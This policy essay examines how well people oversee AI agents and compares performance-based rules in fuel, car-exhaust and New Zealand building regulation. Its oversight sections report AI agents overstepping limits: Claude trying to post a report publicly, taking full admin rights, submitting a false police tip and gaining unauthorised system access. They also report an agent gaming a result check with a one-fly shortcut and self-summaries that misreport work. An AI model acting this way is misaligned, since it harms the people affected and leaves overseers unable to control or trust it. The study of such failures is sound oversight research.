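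A 97 per cent approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. But the rate is suspicious because users of the same product reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People evidently read plans, perhaps because a plan is short, in plain language, and arrives while they still care how the work is done. The 39 per cent measures engagement rather than accuracy, since a user may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach.

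Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

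Some evidence favours human review. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them by paying attention. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment shows that typical review is poor, but it doesn't show that careful review is useless.

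### Approving a plan and missing the steps

An overseer can also read everything on the screen carefully and miss a problem because the screen doesn't show it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how this happened in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the measurements for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

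This case is a problem for performance standards as well as for human oversight, because a check on the result alone would have passed the agent. Measuring many results would help, since a shortcut that works by luck on one set of flies should fail on others, but a single test before launch would not. Where the method itself matters, as it does to a scientist or to a claimant who wants to know why the office refused help, even a good average result is not enough because it doesn't show the method.

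Reviewing the plan beforehand wouldn't necessarily have revealed the shortcut either. Passi and Singh describe gaps between the user's goal, the agent's plan and the agent's actions, with room for error at each stage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Anthropic's internal incidents show why that is risky. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both, but a user who had approved "upload the report" would have found nothing wrong with the plan.

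The equivalent in the welfare office would be an officer who approves an agent's plan to check income, request missing payslips and decide the claim. The agent can't open this year's tax record, so it uses last year's, from when the claimant still had a job. It then refuses the claim in a letter that looks like any other refusal.

Reading the full record of the agent's work would reveal the substitution, but it takes time. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this one trivia question, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agent to summarise its own work is quicker but unreliable, because its summary can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

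Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. In the products they observed, companies tended to give users ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglected the knowledge and visibility users need to decide when to intervene. Their qualitative evidence explains how a failure gets past a competent person, but it can't establish how often that happens in other workplaces.

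They also argue that better agents may be harder to oversee, since people relax when a system is nearly always right. This is plausible because mistakes become rare. An officer checking an agent that errs once in ten cases sees a mistake several times a day. If the agent errs once in a thousand cases, the officer may go a week without seeing a mistake but has to stay just as alert.

### Tired reviewers and lost skills

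Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly that overseeing an AI agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument builds on Ben Green's 2022 review of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less able that operator is to take over when the machine fails.

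The welfare officer used to decide claims from the documents and so knew from experience that a one-off insurance payout isn't income. After two years of approving the agent's decisions, the officer has had little chance to use that knowledge, and new staff may never have learned it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will favour such output, which is harder to scrutinise, even without any intent on the agent's part.

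The paper relies on other people's studies and contains no new measurements. Some of those studies are directly relevant. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, covering several medical centres, raised the concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI, though such a study can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same hospitals. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is less relevant to whether someone would miss an error in a benefit refusal.

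The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it is evidence of fatigue, not lost skill. The difference matters to a drafter because a break or a change of task might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't teach an officer how to assess a claim. Direct experimental evidence supports the point about fatigue in the case of agents. The point about skill is a reasonable inference from other kinds of work, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

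Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise one action after another within a plan that keeps changing. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. An office could check by having officers decide some claims without the agent every few months and tracking their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend regular unaided work to preserve skill, so measuring accuracy would take little extra work.

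### When review does help

Human review has worked in some of the cases described so far. Reviewers at Michigan's unemployment agency seem to have prevented many false fraud accusations. The outside reviewer in the Cigna case corrected a refusal that two company doctors had signed. The biologists found the substituted fly.

The people in the last two cases had something to check the machine's answer against and weren't trying to clear a queue of thousands. The outside reviewer had the medical record, and the biologists had the agent's steps and a clear idea of the proper method.

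The laboratory also has a check that takes only seconds. When an agent analyses how a fly walks, one of the researchers looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An officer could use a similar aid, such as a chart of declared income beside recorded income for each refusal. These aids catch only the errors they are designed to expose. The same researcher described a fault that shifted every label by one video frame but left the graph looking plausible.

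Changing the order of work may also help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer can't anchor theirs. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when design features made them think before accepting, but note that users may dislike such features. They also advise against assigning reviewing to anyone who gains from approving the output, and against productivity targets that penalise scrutiny.

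The welfare office could combine several of these measures by sending officers fewer cases, showing them the underlying documents and asking for their view first. The evidence for these measures comes from a few experiments and individual cases, and no study described here has tested the combination on people who oversee agents. A regulator could therefore reasonably require the office to show that its own arrangement works.

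### A false police tip that went unnoticed for months

In the examples so far, a person looked at a decision and let it through. With agents, it is also possible that nobody looks until long afterwards.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the submission until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

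The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but the spam marking at the receiving end, not anyone watching the model, kept the tip from detectives.

This case shows how long an agent's action in the outside world can go unreported, even at a company that studies such behaviour, though it was the company's own test and not an example of formal compliance with a human-oversight duty. If a welfare agent wrongly stopped a monthly payment and the office took 81 days to tell the claimant, the claimant would miss two or three payments. The interval combines the time Anthropic took to discover the submission with the time it took to tell the police. A rule about late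 detection should measure those separately, because closer monitoring can shorten only the time to discovery.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another delay. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found the incident no earlier than August. Its first search, which used AI to check about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set.

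The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. At two minutes each, one person would need about 200 working years to read the 9.2 million. A machine has to do the first reading on this scale, and to check whether it missed anything, people need to read a sample of what it cleared as well as what it flagged.

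### Signs of an empty duty

An inspector who suspects that an overseer has stopped overseeing can look for four signs. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the inspector needs to follow up on any that appear.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer approves almost everything | The system is almost always right | How many approved decisions prove wrong when someone independent re-examines a sample |
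| Each case gets only a few seconds | The cases are simple, or software has already checked the facts | Whether anyone could read the necessary evidence in that time, and whether harder cases take longer |
| The overseer never overrides the system | There was nothing to correct | Whether appeals or later audits have found errors in the same cases |
| The overseer catches no planted errors | There were very few, or they were unrealistically hard | Results from more planted errors of the kinds that occur in practice |

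The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether an officer overturned the right refusals. Suppose 30 of the welfare agent's 1,000 daily refusals are wrong. A perfect officer would overturn those 30 and approve the other 970, which is the same 97 per cent approval rate that Anthropic found among its users. An officer who overturned 30 refusals at random would have the same rate but would, on average, correct only about one of the 30 mistakes. A regulator therefore shouldn't set a quota for overrides, because an officer could meet it without reading any of the cases.

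Average time can mislead in a similar way. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of 20 difficult files and a second on each of the other 980 averages about 13 seconds a file, the same as an officer who spends 13 seconds on every file. The first officer may be triaging sensibly, while the second is almost certainly not reviewing the files, so an inspector needs the time spent on each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They also treat it as a warning when a reviewer no longer asks for further information, even as the stakes rise.

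Planting known errors in the work stream gives the most direct evidence of whether the overseer catches mistakes, because the tester knows the right answer. Even a few planted errors can be informative. An overseer who catches half of all errors would miss five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so five misses are strong evidence of a worse catch rate. Catching one out of five is little reassurance, because someone who caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, 13.6 per cent, would catch at least one of five about half the time.

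Reviewers who know about these measures may try to meet them without reviewing carefully. If the office sets a minimum of 30 seconds per file, an officer can open the file, wait and sign without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. Planted errors are harder to catch without reading the file, as long as they look like real cases and officers can't tell when to expect them.

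Much of the necessary data already exists, because software that records an approval usually also records the time. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One director had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna already had these figures, but Maryland's insurance regulator was responding to a reporter's description when it said the system raised "some red flags".

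## What happened when regulators set results instead of methods

People drafting AI rules may prefer to require a result directly if an overseer can sign a thousand files without improving any of them. Regulators outside AI have done this for more than fifty years, with very mixed success.

The usual argument for performance standards is that they cost less. Suppose two factories could each remove ten tonnes of soot a year with a $1 million filter, but the second could remove the same amount by changing its fuel, for $200,000. A rule that requires filters would cost the two firms $2 million, while a rule that requires each to cut ten tonnes would cost them $1.2 million and leave the air equally clean. The second rule would also let either firm adopt a better method as soon as someone invents it.

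May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, collected researchers' expectations of performance-based rules and suggested treating them all as hypotheses. The researchers were fairly confident that firms would gain flexibility and pay no more to comply, but they also expected inspectors to apply the rules less consistently, and they disagreed about the cost to government. None of the studies addressed the cost to the people the rules protect.

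Thirteen years later, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still found the reasons for preferring performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural". Coglianese's summary of that article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, lists several ways these standards go wrong. Firms may cheat on the measurement, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, or pass the test in a way that defeats its purpose. They may also achieve the required result but cause a problem the regulator forgot to measure, as when medicine caps designed to keep out children also kept out many adults. Any kind of rule can have these problems, but Coglianese thinks a narrow numerical goal can make them worse.

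### Petrol limits and the wrong compounds

Ground-level ozone damages people's lungs. It forms in the air from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), a large group of chemicals that includes many of the vapours from petrol. Some VOCs are almost 80 times as reactive as others.

From 1989 the American federal government limited emissions of volatile organic compounds (VOCs) from petrol, and from 1995 it required a cleaner "reformulated" petrol in areas with bad ozone pollution. Refiners could meet these limits by removing whichever VOCs they chose. In 1996 California introduced its own petrol standard, with a tighter overall limit and separate caps on the most reactive compounds.

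Auffhammer and Kellogg's *Clearing the Air?* (2011) used this patchwork to test whether the rules reduced ozone. An earlier version of the paper names the two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in ozone where a rule took effect with the change over the same period where it didn't. Regression discontinuity looks for a sudden drop in ozone at the date a rule began. Petrol suits both methods because a new blend goes into every car on the road at once, so any benefit should appear almost immediately.

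They found that the federal rules had, on average, no significant effect on ozone, while California's petrol cut ozone by 16 per cent in the Los Angeles–San Diego area, which had the state's worst air. In *Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*, an article in Resources, the same two economists attribute the federal result to refiners complying as cheaply as they could. Refiners mainly took out butane, which is easy to remove and counts towards the VOC limit but forms relatively little ozone. The more reactive olefins and aromatic hydrocarbons cost more to remove, and the federal limit gave refiners no extra credit for removing them.

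How regulators measure results may matter more than how much freedom they give firms. Suppose removing a tonne of butane costs $100, and removing a tonne of a compound that forms ten times as much ozone costs $500. A refiner who must remove ten tonnes of VOCs will remove butane for $1,000. If the limit instead counted each compound by the ozone it forms, the refiner could still choose what to remove, but the cheapest choice would be one tonne of the reactive compound, which would prevent the same amount of ozone for $500.

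The study shows that the federal rule let refiners comply cheaply in a way that did almost nothing to reduce ozone, but it can't show how much of California's success came from precision alone. California's limits were also tighter, and they cost refiners 8 to 11 cents a gallon, compared with 1 to 1.5 cents for the federal limits. Even California's petrol seems to have done little to reduce ozone in parts of the state where ozone is less sensitive to these compounds.

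In a preliminary working paper, *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, Aldy and Auffhammer (2023) rebuilt the data and extended them to 2020. They split the period at 2004, when stricter national rules for cars and for sulphur in petrol began to apply. Their preferred model has the most controls for trends already under way.

| Petrol | Effect on ozone, 1992–2003 | Effect on ozone, 2004–2020 |
|---|---|---|
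| Federal reformulated | 3 to 5 per cent lower (preferred model: 5) | Mixed across models, and none in the preferred one |
| Californian | 8 to 15 per cent lower (preferred model: 10) | 13 to 31 per cent lower in six models, but no significant effect in the preferred one |

These results soften the 2011 conclusion. Federal reformulated petrol apparently did reduce ozone in its early years, by about half as much as California's. Aldy and Auffhammer note that the 2011 study had estimated reductions of 2 to 3 per cent for this petrol in some models. They also conclude that California's petrol still brings large improvements, but their preferred model doesn't support that for the later period. The effects of California's petrol rule are hard to separate from those of its exhaust limits, because the state was tightening the limits over the same years and the petrol rule took effect on a single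 date and has applied year-round since.

One reason federal reformulated petrol stopped helping is that cars became much cleaner. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected it to cut nitrogen oxides by 22 per cent. That would be 132 milligrams a mile for a 2000 car emitting the federal limit of 600, but about 15 for an average 2010 car, which was allowed 70. Drivers in the areas covered still paid an estimated 6 to 9 cents a gallon extra between 2000 and 2012.

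The EPA had estimated what the federal petrol would cost and how much it would cut emissions, but not what it would do to ozone. Anyone drafting the welfare office's error-rate rule could make a similar mistake. If the rule counts every wrongful refusal equally, the office will start with the errors that are easiest to fix, such as refusals over a missing payslip. It might reach the two-in-a-hundred threshold while still wrongly refusing disabled claimants, whose cases take hours to assess and who lose far more when refused.

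### Exhaust limits and cleaner cars

Limits on car exhaust have a much better record. American rules cap the grams of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides a car may emit per mile, and let carmakers choose the technology. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022) reports that emissions of all three from new vehicles have fallen by more than 99 per cent since regulation began. The average new vehicle emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and half a gram in 2020.

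Engines might have become cleaner without any rule, so Jacobsen and colleagues looked for cases where the limits changed for some vehicles but not others. California began limiting carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1966, and emissions fell there that year. In the rest of the country, they fell only in 1968, when federal limits began. Carmakers evidently had the technology by 1966 but didn't fit it where the law didn't require it. Buyers gave them little reason to, since few people know how much pollution their car emits.

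To study the 1990s, the economists compared cars with light trucks, because new emissions limits tightened more for some trucks. To study the 2000s, when the rules added fleetwide averages, they checked whether a vehicle model's test results when new predicted its emissions years later, using about 12 million tests from Colorado's compulsory inspections.

They measure the effect of the limits as an elasticity, the percentage change in emissions for each 1 per cent change in the limit. Their preferred estimate for the 1960s is 0.8, so tightening a limit by 10 per cent cut emissions by about 8 per cent. Most of their estimates across the three periods lie between 0.5 and 1, and they conclude that the limits caused between half and all of the long decline in emissions. The evidence is strong because the timing of the limits differs between places and types of vehicle, and controlling for petrol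 prices and other environmental rules hardly changes the 1990s result.

The limits also led to new technology, as advocates of performance standards promise. Catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into harmless ones, weren't ready for general use in the 1960s, and carmakers developed them to comply. By the mid-1970s the limits effectively required a converter in every car. The US Office of Management and Budget, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, considers it misleading to call a rule a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it. That seems too strict here, because the government could demand the result before anyone could have written a workable specification for the device.

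The EPA has to certify that each model meets the limits before it goes on sale, using results from a standard laboratory test, scaled up for expected wear. Carmakers later test samples of vehicles that people have driven for years, and the EPA audits some of those tests. If a model fails, the carmaker has to recall and repair it. Recalls covered about 80 million vehicles between 1975 and 2008, or 16 per cent of those sold, although some involved only minor reclassifications. Because recalls are expensive and wear is hard to predict, carmakers aimed well below the limit, and new vehicles typically emitted about half what the law allowed.

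When the first limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons took effect, emissions of nitrogen oxides rose slightly. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that carmakers had adjusted combustion in ways that reduced the regulated gases but increased nitrogen oxides, which had no federal limit until 1972.

The limits were also not the cheapest way to get cleaner air. A policy is cost-effective only if removing one more gram of pollution costs about the same from every source. Otherwise, shifting effort to the cheaper source would achieve the same reduction for less. Exhaust limits apply mainly to new vehicles, and the later tests stop once a vehicle is 10 to 15 years old. In Colorado's 2014 inspections, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70 to 80 per cent of the pollution, mostly because manufacturers had built them to looser limits. Stricter limits can also keep old cars on the road longer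 by making new ones more expensive.

Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that annual registration fees based on the damage each type of vehicle does would bring gains of around $300 billion. American states tend to charge lower fees for vehicles that do more damage. An 18-year-old vehicle causes about $700 a year more pollution damage than a four-year-old one, but its owner pays $40 less in fees.

Although the limits were more expensive than necessary, Jacobsen and colleagues put the benefits of those introduced from 2004 at 10 to 15 times their cost. They compare stricter limits with looser ones or with fees, but don't estimate what a rule requiring a particular device would have achieved.

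Like stricter exhaust limits, the AI Act's exemption for older systems could delay their replacement, because a private firm that replaced an unreliable one would have to meet the new requirements.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand's building rules used to specify materials and methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with a code, in force from January 1993, that described how a building should perform. Builders could follow official "acceptable solutions" or propose an alternative and show that it met the code. The government hoped this would make building cheaper and more inventive.

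In the following years Mediterranean-style houses became popular, with no eaves, several balconies and a smooth outer skin of plaster or fibre cement. Many had no gap behind the skin for water to drain away, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frame. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into small cracks. Water got in, couldn't get out and rotted the frames.

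Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) stress in *Weathertight buildings* that nobody chose this combination as a whole. Designers and builders made separate changes for separate reasons, and each change removed a feature that had kept older houses dry. Regulators and the industry were slow to react when the first failures appeared.

Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, quotes the best-known estimate of the damage, which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) made for the government in 2009. It put the number of affected homes between 22,000 and 89,000, and the cost of repairing a consensus figure of 42,000 at NZ$11.3 billion. Many people treat that as the cost of switching to a performance-based code. Layton argues that it isn't, and makes a series of rough adjustments:

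| Adjustment | Cost in NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discount future repairs to 1991 at 8 per cent a year | 1.9 |
| Leave out failures likely under the old rules as well | 1.46 |
| Leave out sales tax, which is a transfer to the government | 1.30 |
| Add 10 per cent for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

New Zealanders put up buildings worth NZ$77.4 billion, in 1991 prices, between 1993 and 2005. Layton calculates that the reform would have paid for itself if greater freedom had made building about 1.8 per cent more productive. That threshold is probably too low, because Layton discounts the repair costs back to 1991 but not the value of the buildings. Discounting both would raise it to more than 3 per cent if construction was spread evenly over the period. The calculation also omits illness from mould and the strain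 on families. Layton found the actual productivity gain hard to quantify, so nobody can say with confidence whether the reform was a net loss.

Defenders of the code reply that the standard was sound and that people failed to enforce it. A column in the trade magazine Building Today claims that not one leaking building complied with the code. If the code required walls to keep water out, this is true almost by definition, because any wall that lets water in breaks it. But an inspector has to predict whether a new wall will leak in five years, and the code gave little help with that. The Hunn report, an official inquiry that May describes, found that the code had too little detail about moisture from outside, that there were no approved methods for keeping buildings weathertight, and that the system for certifying cladding was poor.

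Enforcement was weak. The Act didn't require anyone to inspect a building during construction. Developers could choose between the local council and a private certifier, and councils had to accept the private certificates. According to May, neither councils nor private certifiers could judge unfamiliar designs, many private certifiers were poorly trained, and developers could shop around for the most lenient approval. When owners sued, many builders had gone out of business, so councils often paid.

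The defenders are therefore partly right to blame enforcement, since the same reform had weakened inspection, but a code that sets only results is also harder to enforce. Inspectors who could compare a wall with a drawing under the old rules now had to understand how an untested wall would behave in the rain.

The old rules might not have prevented the leaks. Layton quotes May's view that the problems would still have arisen, but that officials would very likely have noticed them before they became a crisis. British Columbia had similar failures under a different system. Both official inquiries in New Zealand supported keeping the performance-based approach. Parliament replaced the Act in 2004 and moved partly back towards prescription. According to the Building Today column, the code is still performance-based in name, but detailed compliance documents have overwhelmed it.

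Zuccollo and Hensen conclude from this that even a rule with a net benefit won't last politically if it allows large losses to fall on one group and has no plan for dealing with them. An error-rate rule for welfare decisions could fail for the same reason if most of the permitted errors fell on, say, recent migrants, however low the overall rate was.

### Rules about management

When results are rare or slow to appear, regulators often turn to management-based rules. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of their 2018 study, describes this as reasonable where the danger comes from how the parts of a particular plant interact, since the regulator may not know about that danger. But the same conditions make it hard to tell whether the rules work, because a refinery can go a year without an explosion through good management or luck.

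The committee encourages regulators to track near misses instead, but warns that near misses may not be closely enough related to major accidents to support an enforceable limit. They are more useful for showing a firm or a regulator where to look.

The committee also advises regulators to consider whether they can audit and inspect firms' systems well enough before adopting such rules. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) examined building, fire, food and nuclear plant rules that regulate either results or firms' own systems, and found gaps in accountability that can undermine both approaches. Those gaps can also lead to subtle forms of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An auditor who can't tell whether an AI developer's risk analysis is good is in much the same position as New Zealand's certifiers were when assessing a new kind of wall.

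### What separated success from failure

The National Academies committee concluded that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of different kinds of rule are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research comparing them is lacking. There are gaps even in research on air pollution, one of the better-studied fields. In *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues find that tradable pollution permits cut emissions further and more cheaply than conventional mandates, but that nobody has rigorously evaluated specific technology requirements. Drafters therefore have few direct tests of whether requiring a result works better than requiring a method for the same problem.

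The petrol, exhaust and building cases don't fill that gap, and three cases are too few to establish a general rule. But they suggest three conditions a drafter should check before relying on a performance standard.

The measured result has to track the harm. The petrol case is the clearest evidence for this because little else went wrong. Refiners met the federal limits and their petrol reached every car at once, but the limits counted a tonne of butane the same as a tonne of something far more harmful. The exhaust limits, by contrast, measured the pollutants themselves.

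The result also has to appear soon enough for someone to act on it. A laboratory can measure a new car's exhaust in half an hour, but rot inside a wall took years to show, and builders kept using the same design in the meantime. Cars also deteriorate slowly, but regulators responded by testing older vehicles and making carmakers pay for repairs.

Finally, somebody competent has to check whether firms meet the standard, and firms that fail must face consequences. Carmakers that failed faced recalls, while New Zealand's developers could choose their own checker. Supporters of performance standards accept the need for enforcement. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours market-based policy, advises agencies to set out a clear plan for testing and enforcement and to consider large penalties where cheating is likely.

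Wrongful refusals of benefit could meet all three conditions if the rule weighted errors by the harm they caused and an independent officer re-examined a sample every month. Other harms from the same agent would be harder to regulate this way. If its letters discourage eligible people from applying, there is no refusal to re-examine. A fault that cuts off thousands of claimants at once might happen only once in ten years, and a low monthly error rate would give the regulator little warning of it.

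## Rules rewritten for machines with no human operator

Unlike the rules on petrol, car exhaust and leaking walls, rules on driving, flying and prescribing were written for jobs done by people, which machines have now begun to do in whole or in part. American regulators have therefore had to decide what to do with wording clearly meant for a human driver, pilot or doctor.

### Who counts as a car's driver

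American vehicle safety standards set out what a new car must have and how it must perform. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acknowledges that it developed them when every vehicle had a human driver. According to Carrier Management (2022), the standards for protecting occupants assumed that a vehicle would have a steering wheel, a driver's seat and manual controls. Other standards require a brake pedal and windscreen wipers, on the assumption that someone will brake by foot and look through the windscreen.

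In November 2015, Google sent NHTSA a design for a car that didn't need a human driver. Google didn't want to add controls just to satisfy the standards. Automotive Fleet quotes Google's worry that occupants might use the controls to override the system and make the car less safe.

In February 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel told Google that, for this design, "driver" would mean the self-driving system and none of the occupants, according to Insurance Journal's *Software Qualifies as a Driver, Says U.S. Safety Agency* (2016). The agency could have told Google to wait for new standards instead. The chief counsel reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" (quoted by Consumer Watchdog).

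Treating the computer as the driver was quick because it changed no text. It also made sense of requirements addressed to a driver. For example, a carmaker that must warn the driver of a fault could perhaps send the warning to the computer. But a requirement for a foot pedal still applied, even though a computer has no foot to press it with.

The letter also did not show that the computer could drive. Google still had to prove that its cars met a safety standard written for human drivers, as The Robot Report noted. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quoted the transportation secretary as saying that the burden of proof remained on manufacturers.

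A carmaker whose design doesn't comply with a safety standard can petition NHTSA for a temporary exemption. NHTSA can then examine that one vehicle closely and leave the standard intact for everyone else. But an exemption gives the next manufacturer no guidance on what to build, and NHTSA had a lot of wording to review. Its research project on automated vehicles examined 81 safety standards.

The first major rewrite came in 2022 and covered crash protection. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, the new rule requires vehicles without manual controls to give occupants the same high level of protection as current passenger vehicles. This was a relatively easy case because the standard already aimed to protect occupants, who need the same protection whoever is driving.

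In 2026 NHTSA turned to the controls themselves, with proposals that apply only to automated vehicles that have no manual driving controls:

| Existing requirement | What it assumes | Proposed change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand- and foot-operated brake controls | Somebody presses them | Drop the controls | Limits on stopping distance |
| Display showing the selected gear | Somebody reads it | Drop the display | The other parts of the same standard |
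| Windscreen wiping, washing and defrosting | Somebody looks through the glass | Drop all three | A general duty to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable safety risks |

The gear display proposal, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), and the wiper proposal both date from March. The brake proposal followed in June, and *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) describes it as the start of a rulemaking. On 3 June, NHTSA also published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text from the standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

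The brake proposal is the most straightforward of the three because a pedal is a means of stopping the car, and NHTSA already limits stopping distance and would keep that limit. But a stopping-distance test only measures how well a car stops once the brakes are applied, and it assumes a driver will notice a child in the road. Removing the pedal therefore doesn't reduce braking performance, but the rule would still not test the judgement that the driver used to provide, and it is hard to say how many miles of driving would be enough to test it.

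The wiper proposal gives up more because it would replace a design standard with a general duty. Wipers let a driver see the road in the rain, and an automated car still has to sense it. PolicyRisk's *No Wipers Needed?* reports that NHTSA would treat a failure to monitor the sensors or clear obstructions from them as a possible safety defect. The regulator would have no specific wet-weather requirement to hold a new car to.

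Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, note that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark might one day let carmakers use infrared instead of lights. A standard for automated cars could likewise require the system to detect a pedestrian at a given distance in heavy rain, and let the maker choose wipers, heated covers or a different sensor.

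### Seeing and avoiding other aircraft

American flight rules require anyone operating an aircraft to keep watch and "see and avoid" others. With a drone, the person keeping watch is on the ground. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under Part 107, which has governed most commercial drones since 2016, a pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight. The rule assumes that somebody can spot an approaching plane and steer the drone out of its way.

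That is reasonable for a roof inspection but a serious obstacle after a disaster, when operators may need to survey dozens of miles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first handled longer flights case by case, through what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper describes it as performance-based, but much of it is prescriptive. It would bar drones from carrying people. They would also have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites chosen in advance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

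Drones must currently give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones in certain circumstances. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in class B or C controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

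Suppose a farmer is flying an old two-seater with no transmitter at 300 feet over open fields, where none of the exceptions applies. A drone that relies on broadcasts to find other aircraft won't detect the plane, so the farmer would have to spot a small machine from a moving cockpit and get out of its way. The proposal would shift the assumed human role from an observer on the ground to the pilot, who gains nothing from the drone's flight and may be worse placed to prevent a collision.

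The argument for the change is that if nearly every aircraft broadcasts its position, drones can avoid nearly all of them more reliably than a person watching the sky can. Requiring the remaining pilots to yield also gives them a reason to buy the equipment. The FAA could instead require every low-flying aircraft to broadcast, at the expense of owners of old planes, or require drones to detect aircraft that don't, at the expense of drone operators. A true performance standard would limit how often drones come dangerously close to any other aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

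DroneXL (2026) calls the right-of-way change the most contested provision in the proposal. The FAA reopened public comment in January 2026 specifically on right of way and electronic broadcasting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

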